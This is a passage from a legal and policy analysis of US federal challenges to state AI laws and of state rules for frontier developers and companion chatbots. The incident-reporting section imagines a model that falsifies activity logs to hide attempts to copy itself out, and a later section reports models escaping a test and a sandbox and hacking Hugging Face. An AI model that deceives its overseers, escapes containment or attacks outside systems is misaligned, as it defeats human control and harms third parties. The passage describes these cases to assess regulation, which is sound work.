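xAI objected most to how the act defined "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour a protected group, but not the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was making developers separate the discrimination it disliked from the discrimination it liked, and forcing them to adjust their models accordingly. Each violation could have cost $20,000. xAI also called the act too vague to follow,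 since it reached "any use" of AI to generate content that served as a basis for a consequential decision.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. Colorado did not object, and the court agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. This probably explains why the department argued only equal protection in its own complaint and left interstate commerce, the order's most prominent theory, to xAI. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

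Colorado never answered these claims in court. On the day the department joined, all three parties asked the judge to pause the case, because legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April. Weiser had agreed to it and the judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional, so Jung, who counted the pause as the Task Force's first win, overstated it by writing that the court had "fully blocked enforcement". Weiser also had little reason to fight for the act, which he had called "really problematic" the previous August.

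Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but the rewrite was already under way. In March, before xAI sued, Polis had published a proposal to drop the act's bias audits and its detailed plans for reducing risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The 30 June deadline was also approaching, and Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, predicted in April that legislators would meet it.

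The replacement removed most of what xAI had challenged, so xAI would need to rewrite its complaint to continue the lawsuit. But the pause also covers the replacement, because Chung's order applies to any law passed in that session to replace or amend the 2024 act. xAI does not have to request an injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Colorado may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward.

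By 16 November xAI had not filed its request, and the only activity on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. A lawsuit over a repealed act can therefore delay enforcement of its milder replacement, and the delay grows if Colorado is slow to write its rules. It is less clear whether companies other than xAI benefit. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, but Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI.

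### Undue burden on interstate commerce

Courts can strike down a state law that unduly burdens commerce between states, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The clearest violation is a law that favours local companies over outside ones. Most state AI laws treat both alike, so challengers have to show an undue burden in some other way, which is harder.

In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged California's pork ban and lost. They argued that California was in effect telling farmers in other states how to raise pigs. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere.

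xAI relied on a footnote in *Ross*. It distinguishes laws that directly regulate "out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". Colorado's act protected any Colorado resident, wherever that person happened to be. If a clinic in another state used Grok, xAI's model, to make a medical decision about a visitor from Denver, xAI could be liable in Colorado. This is a fair complaint, and a court might well stop Colorado from applying the act to such a case. But that would leave the act standing inside Colorado. xAI also can't easily claim to have no connection to the state, because its own complaint says that Grok has many registered users there.

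Challengers probably have a better argument in the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have meant building a packing plant there when the grower already had one just across the border in California. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower because a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The pork producers lost on this test too, but the justices divided over it, and six kept it available for laws that treat local and outside companies alike.

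Under this test, xAI argued that it would have to alter Grok for the whole country, and perhaps retrain it, to prevent a harm for which Colorado's legislature had cited no evidence. Ropes & Gray expects states to reply that a company need only change what it offers inside the state, which may be easier for an AI service than for a website. That reply works well for a notice to a loan applicant or a chatbot's warning to a teenager, but less well for a rule about training, because a company can't easily train a separate model for each state.

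Even so, the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers would not be easy to challenge. They mostly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents. A challenger would have to show that the burden of complying far outweighs the laws' potential benefit in preventing mass deaths.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express its views. xAI cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI argued that Colorado was likewise making it change Grok's answers on contested subjects such as racial justice.

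This argument works only if a court accepts that a model's output is the developer's own speech, which is unsettled. That claim is most plausible for a chatbot's answer to a political question. A number that ranks loan applicants looks much more like ordinary business conduct, which states may regulate even when it involves words or figures. Colorado's act dealt with consequential decisions, so most of what it covered was closer to the loan ranking.

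Many state AI laws require disclosure rather than a change in output, and courts are usually more lenient about disclosure requirements. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may make a business disclose plain facts about its services if the requirement reasonably serves a state interest. Two rulings in 2026 favored the states. In March a federal judge refused to block California's law on summaries of training data, which xAI had also challenged, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. xAI appealed. In August a judge in Manhattan dismissed a suit by X, Musk's social network, against a New York law that requires platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation.

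The ruling on the New York law could help states defend AI disclosure rules, although the law is not about AI. Judge John Cronan dismissed X's lawsuit, finding that the law asked for "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the company's policies (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech*). In 2024, however, a federal appeals court sided with X against key parts of a similar California law because they made the company give its opinion on what counts as hate speech or extremism. State disclosure rules are thus easier to defend when they ask for facts, such as whether a company used AI to reject a job applicant, than when they ask a company to describe its own product as biased or harmful.

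### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Courts are extremely suspicious of government decisions that depend on race. In the leading recent case, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act compelled discrimination and also permitted it. The first argument concerned disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than another. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants, although it wasn't designed to consider race. The department argued that the lender, fearing liability, would adjust the software until the gap closed, and so would treat applicants differently by race. The department based its claim that the act permitted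 discrimination on the exemption for AI that widens a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

The first argument would have very large consequences if courts accepted it, because federal employment and housing laws already allow claims over disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution forbids such claims. xAI cited those federal laws in its complaint as proof that Colorado didn't need another one. A duty to take reasonable care is also not a quota. A lender could comply by removing a factor that doesn't help predict repayment, which would make its software more accurate as well as less unequal.

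The exemption was more vulnerable, because it openly favoured some uses of group identity. But seeking more applicants from a group is different from giving them preference in the final choice, and a judge who disliked the exemption could have struck out only that part of the act. The theory also applies to few other state AI laws now. It doesn't cover requirements for frontier model safety plans or for disclosing that a chatbot is a machine, and the states have mostly stopped passing broad laws on algorithmic discrimination.

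### The Task Force's record

In Colorado, the federal government joined a case that xAI had started, as a full party with its own complaint. The AP's June report that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law is therefore true only if going to court means starting a case. The Justice Department's press release on the intervention did not mention the Task Force, as Cooper and colleagues noted, although Trump had created it for this kind of work.

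The Justice Department took a smaller part in a second case later that summer. Minnesota had banned "nudification" technology, which alters a picture of a person to show realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that the ban restricted speech based on its content. In August the department filed a statement of interest in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Such a statement gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. The filing compared Minnesota's ban with federal laws against the same kind of harm (Mealey's, 2026, *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss*).

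This filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement to the AP in June that it would not target state laws meant to protect consumers and children. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, says the ban is aimed at child and revenge pornography. The department could answer that xAI, not the government, chose the target, but that makes little difference to a state that has to defend its law.

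On 4 September, the judge refused to block the ban. The main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, so the ruling is only weak evidence of whether that argument would succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

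| State law | xAI sued | Federal role | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: summaries of training data | December 2025 | None by April 2026 | Judge refused an injunction in March 2026; xAI appealed |
| Colorado: 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination | 9 April 2026 | Joined as a party | Paused by agreement, with no ruling on the claims |
| Minnesota: ban on nudification technology | 27 July 2026 | Filed a statement of interest | Judge refused an injunction on 4 September; xAI appealed |

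By late November, the Justice Department had apparently still not filed its own case against a state AI law. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast listed as an open question whether the Task Force would produce any court ruling before Congress wrote a statute. The department had created another AI task force earlier that month, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

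### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

On 1 July, more than three months after its 11 March deadline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement interprets the federal ban on deceptive business practices as overriding state laws that make AI less accurate. It describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", meaning that the conflict alone would displace the state law.

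*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the proposal singled out the Colorado act, which the state had already repealed. The proposal would have serious problems even against a law still in force. The FTC has long enforced its ban on deception alongside similar state laws and often works with the states on cases, so it is hard to argue that Congress wanted the federal ban to override state law. Ropes & Gray also expects states to invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance.

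The theory also stretches the meaning of deception. A company deceives its customers if it misleads them about something that matters to them. A bank that adjusts its lending software to satisfy a state law, and says so, does not mislead its customers. It is unclear what a "truthful output" would be when the output predicts whether someone will repay a loan in five years.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC on 31 July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is a little too broad, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law, but it is a good objection to a policy statement, which only announces how an agency reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of a badly labelled drug won damages under state law. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food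 and Drug Administration's view that its approval of drug labels preempted such claims.

On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the FTC's statement as proposed. Companies could cite a final version in court, and the administration could use it to warn states about laws it dislikes, but the statement would not relieve any company of a duty under state law.

### The missing Commerce list and the Federal Communications Commission

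The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was also due on 11 March. The department had not published it by 22 June, according to WLF, and probably still had not by late November. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws, written at that point, named the order, the White House's proposal to Congress and the FTC's statement, but no list.

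A list would have no legal force of its own, but the condition on broadband money depends on it. Trump's order criticised only Colorado's AI law by name, so the list would also have given other states their first official notice of whether the administration objected to their laws.

The FCC was also waiting for the list, because its 90-day period to open a proceeding on a disclosure standard would start only when the list came out. That period had not started when Jung wrote in June.

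Even if the FCC tried to override state AI laws, it would have a weak case. Congress lets it override state laws that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service, such as a telephone line. An AI model is not obviously such a service, and requiring a company to publish a safety plan does not prevent anyone from providing phone service. The FCC also lost a similar case in 2019. It had repealed most of its rules on internet providers and tried to bar states from writing their own, but a federal appeals court held that it could not override state laws in an area where it had said it had no power to regulate.

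### Conditions on broadband money

Congress created the BEAD programme in 2021 with about $42 billion. Under Trump, the Commerce Department pushed states towards cheaper ways of connecting homes, which left many with money they did not need for building networks. States hoped to use it for related purposes, such as teaching people to use the internet. The order puts this leftover money at risk.

The federal government may attach conditions to its grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But a condition must be clear to the states when they accept the money, relate to the purpose of the grant, and not be coercive. In 2012 the Court found coercion when Congress threatened to take away all of states' Medicaid money, which made up over a tenth of the average state's budget. Leftover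 BEAD money is a much smaller share of state budgets, so states would probably lose a coercion argument.

They would do better on the other two requirements. Congress said nothing about AI laws when it created BEAD, and states had applied for the money long before Trump signed the order. The link between rural broadband and a rule on hiring software is also weak. The order told the Commerce Department to explain how differing AI laws hold back services that need fast networks. That reasoning is not absurd, but it would let the department set conditions on almost any state law that affects an online business.

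States could also object that the condition came from the president rather than Congress. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency may add only conditions that Congress has allowed. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that refused to help enforce immigration law, because Congress had not authorised that condition. Congress also considered tying broadband money to state AI laws, but the Senate rejected that moratorium in 2025. But courts are wary of reading much into failed bills, and the 2021 act gives the Commerce Department some discretion over leftover money. Still, the states seem more likely to win.

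No state appears to have lost BEAD money over an AI law. In June, the AP found no sign that the White House had withheld any, and the Commerce Department had not yet published the notice setting out the condition on the funds. But the threat of losing the money stopped bills in Louisiana and Virginia, and it seems to have changed state policy more than any of the order's other tools.

The department's delay may even have helped the federal government. A court may well find that it is too early to sue until the department refuses a state money, or at least publishes a rule for doing so. Meanwhile, state legislators have to guess which bills would put the money at risk, and cautious legislators will avoid more bills than a published list would have named.

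## What states require of the developers of the largest models

The two sides disagree not only about who has the power to regulate AI, but also about how burdensome the state laws are and whether they protect anyone. Of the state laws, those on frontier developers deal with the worst harms and cover the fewest companies. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three states tests models itself or requires developers to get its approval before releasing them.

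Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

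Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Republican leaders of both chambers joined as sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a plan and hire an auditor.

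### Which companies and which catastrophes

The three statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI both qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

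Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the clauses that set fines name only large developers, so a smaller one that broke these rules would apparently not be fined.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

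- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out most of the harm that people now blame on AI. If scammers used a model to steal $1,000 each from two million people in separate frauds, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The definition also excludes harm from information that a user could have found elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

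| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final version signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Threshold for full duties | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
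| Safety plan | Describes the developer's "approach" to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it puts lives in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
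| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The safety plan

A large developer must explain in its plan how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the plan every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

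When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may put these in a system card, a document that many developers already publish with a model. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models.

The companies set their own standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone make a dangerous virus. One promises not to release a model if novices who use it do twice as well as novices who don't. The other promises to weigh the results carefully. Both could comply with California's law, though the second promise is too vague for an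 outsider to check.

New York may be stricter on this point. Its legislators asked for detail and authorised the new office to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. A vague plan that satisfies California might therefore fail in New York, depending on the rules the office writes and whether the attorney general is willing to sue over a badly written plan.

### An incident, step by step

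All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers theft of a model, tampering with one or loss of control over one, but only if someone dies or is injured. The only kind of incident that requires no physical or financial harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

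Lakeshore, an invented company, sells its model nationwide. It trained the model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and took in $520 million in 2027. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, its engineers find that a model they use for ordinary programming has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to outside computers. Nobody is hurt, but the engineers conclude that the model has become much more likely to escape their control and cause a catastrophe.

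| Deadline | Recipient | What Lakeshore must send |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies |
| Tuesday 21 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same facts as in New York |

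If the model had also broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, Lakeshore would have had until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. If Lakeshore rewrote its safety plan afterwards, it would have 30 days to publish the changes. Missing all three reports could cost the company up to $3 million as a first offence, about 0.6% of its revenue.

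Small changes to the story would remove most of these consequences. If the model had falsified its logs in a test of whether it would, Lakeshore would not have to report anything. If the company had taken in $480 million, it would still have to file the reports but would face no fine for failing to do so.

### Whistleblowers

California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes one monthly updates. Illinois copied these rules. New York's negotiators left whistleblower protection out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

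The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. An older California law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. But a programmer outside the safety team who reported a danger that involved no violation of the law would probably have no protection under either statute.

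### Illinois's auditor

Illinois was the first state to keep a requirement for outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had also considered. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, according to CalMatters' bill record, *SB 53* (2025). New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

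From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. For a company that crosses the threshold later, the duty begins 90 days afterwards, which for Lakeshore would be 31 March 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

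The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

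Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act gives neither an explicit right to the unredacted report, so the developer initially decides what the state may read, though it must justify its redactions.

The auditor measures the company mainly against its own plan. If a developer promises two weeks of safety tests for each model and does only one week, the auditor should report a deviation. A developer that promises two days and does them passes, although it tested far less. If Illinois had required two weeks of testing from everyone, both would have failed. The federal draft of June 2026 went further than Illinois by having licensed outsiders judge whether the plan itself was good enough.

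This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise less, because an auditor can catch them breaking any specific promise. Publishing the plans partly offsets this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them, and a company that weakens its plan has to explain why. I still expect vague plans to be common, because few customers are likely to choose a model by reading its developer's safety plan.

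An audit can still reveal things that no outsider could find out, such as whether the promised tests took place. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring proof that the process works. The quality of that proof will depend on the auditors. Illinois forbids the most blatant conflicts of interest, but auditors still have the incentive to be lenient that worried Bullock.

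### What the companies have published, and what they want

The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The law's main effect was to make those plans binding. It has not made them uniform or detailed, and xAI's plan, for example, is cursory.

The first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model without safeguards that its own plan required. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". California's attorney general would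 not comment on the allegation. SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty for what would previously have been only a broken promise, but if the plan is ambiguous, the state must first prove what it meant.

The public cannot see most of what companies file. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents every year, using only anonymised, combined information. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how many incidents companies have reported, if any. If only one or two companies have reported anything, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

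OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then supported New York's law, and NYU Stern's centre notes that neither joined the fierce industry lobbying against the Illinois bill. Although OpenAI supported the New York law, its president helped fund the campaign against the law's co-author, Alex Bores.

### The hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED reported that OpenAI also disclosed a separate case, in which an unreleased model got out of a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. None of that summer's incidents triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

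A model could attack a real business on its own initiative without its developer having to tell the state, because the attack might not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. An escape counts as a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack by a model counts if it causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its own developer, which is different from breaking into another company.

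The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had let in. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told the site that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable for a stolen password or a leaked customer list, but not for a model that breaks out of a test and attacks someone, which is a plausible early sign of the disasters the law is about. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

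OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and it wanted the rules to go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). The request may have served OpenAI's own interests, since stricter rules would also bind its competitors, and the smaller ones would find them harder to afford. But it weakens the claim that SB 53 is already more than the industry can bear.

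### Too weak or too heavy

Critics who want more regulation object that the states require companies to describe their precautions but not to take any particular ones. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the law "foundational but limited". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blamed technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill. New York's legislators gave up more than California's did, since the version they passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines ten times as high as those in the final law.

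Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know which precautions work. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. If a legislature had required particular safety tests in 2025, newer models might well have made them useless. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the state collects useful evidence and acts on it. California collected none under SB 53 from the Hugging Face hack, the most relevant incident of the law's first year.

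California's Department of Technology must advise legislators by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which contains the gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

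The opposite complaint is that a third state law adds to a patchwork (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points to a common template, and DLA Piper (2026) to an "emerging de facto national standard" for transparency. This second view fits the texts of the laws better, because a developer can write one plan in the detail New York asks for, report every incident within 72 hours and use the same documents in all three states. It would still have to deal with three sets of officials, register in New York and Illinois, and pay a share of those two states' costs of administering their laws.

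California and New York may also accept a report made under an equivalent federal standard in place of the one they require. Illinois would let a company satisfy the whole act by following federal rules, but only if those rules require comparable outside audits. No federal statute yet sets such a standard, though the FRONTIER Act would have created one and replaced the state laws.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but AEI still counted only three such laws in October 2026, and Utah's bill had stalled. A fourth state would add little work for a developer if it copied the template, but a great deal if it set its own safety standard or required permission before a release, which no state has done so far.

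## What states require of chatbots, especially with children

Many more states have passed laws on chatbots than on frontier models. Twelve had one by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026): California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Brennen's count of fourteen includes laws that nearly qualify as chatbot laws. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

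The duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the underlying model. All twelve states require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Nearly all add stricter rules for users under 18.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

States differ more in which chatbots they cover than in what they require. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover almost any chatbot that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation, according to *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). In California, Connecticut and Washington, the chatbot must also be able to sustain a relationship over several conversations, whether or not its makers intended that. Oregon's definition, one of the narrowest, covers only chatbots that are designed for such a relationship, remember earlier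 conversations and ask emotional questions unprompted.

A teenager using the same chatbot could have legal protection in one state but not another. Suppose a general assistant remembers what the teenager told it last week and answers warmly, but never asks about feelings unless the teenager mentions them. Idaho's law almost certainly covers this assistant. Connecticut's probably does too, because the assistant can sustain a relationship. Oregon's probably does not, because the assistant never asks about feelings unprompted.

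Most states exempt characters in video games, but the exemption can be narrow. Connecticut exempts a character only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A blacksmith who talks only about swords and quests is exempt, but if players can also tell him about their parents' divorce and get a sympathetic answer, the company loses the exemption and has to determine whether the character can sustain a relationship with them.

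Customer-service bots are also mostly exempt. Washington and Georgia don't exempt those that build relationships or draw emotional responses, so a bank's bot that remembers a customer and asks about her sick mother might fall under Washington's law. Connecticut would probably still exempt it if the bank used it only for customer service and didn't market it as a companion.

Connecticut exempts software designed solely for specific parts of a curriculum, without open-ended companionship. An algebra tutor qualifies, but one that also chats about a pupil's break-up probably does not. California's 2026 law exempts chatbots that universities offer only for education, but has no matching exemption for schools. To avoid the law's requirements, a school's tutoring chatbot would have to fall outside the general definition, for example because it cannot meet a pupil's social needs.

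The table compares the eight states with the most relevant differences. California's row describes its law as amended in September 2026.

| State | Rules for minors apply if the operator | Reminder to minors that it is a machine | Parental controls | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Learns from a device or app store that the user is a child, or treats everyone as one | Periodically | Yes | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional | 1 January 2026; most new duties 1 July 2027 |
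| Colorado | Knows or is reasonably certain | Every three hours, or always visible | Yes | $5,000 per violation, with each output counted separately | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Knows or has reason to believe | Every hour, or always visible | Yes | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho | Knows or is reasonably certain | Every three hours, or always visible | Yes | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, up to $500,000 per operator | 1 July 2027 |
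| Iowa | As in Idaho | As in Idaho | Yes | As in Idaho | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | As in Idaho | As in Idaho | Yes | Actual damages plus at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator | 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | Knows or has reason to believe | Every three hours | No | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Knows, or aims the chatbot at minors | Every hour | No | Up to $7,500 per violation | 1 January 2027 |

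Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Users themselves can sue only in California, Oregon and Washington.

### Notices and crisis plans

Most states require a notice to adults only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Colorado and Washington always require the notice, and operators must repeat it every three hours. In Connecticut and Washington, operators must also take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks it to. Users there may therefore be unable to have a chatbot play a human character.

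When a user mentions suicide or self-harm, the operator must refer the user to help such as the 988 crisis line. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon call for evidence-based methods to detect such messages. Eichen and Leong think this rules out simple keyword filters. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" would miss a boy who writes that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow.

Connecticut and Oregon also require the chatbot's further responses to follow clinical best practice if the user keeps talking about self-harm after the first referral. This seems one of the more useful rules, because otherwise an operator could show a phone number once and let the conversation carry on.

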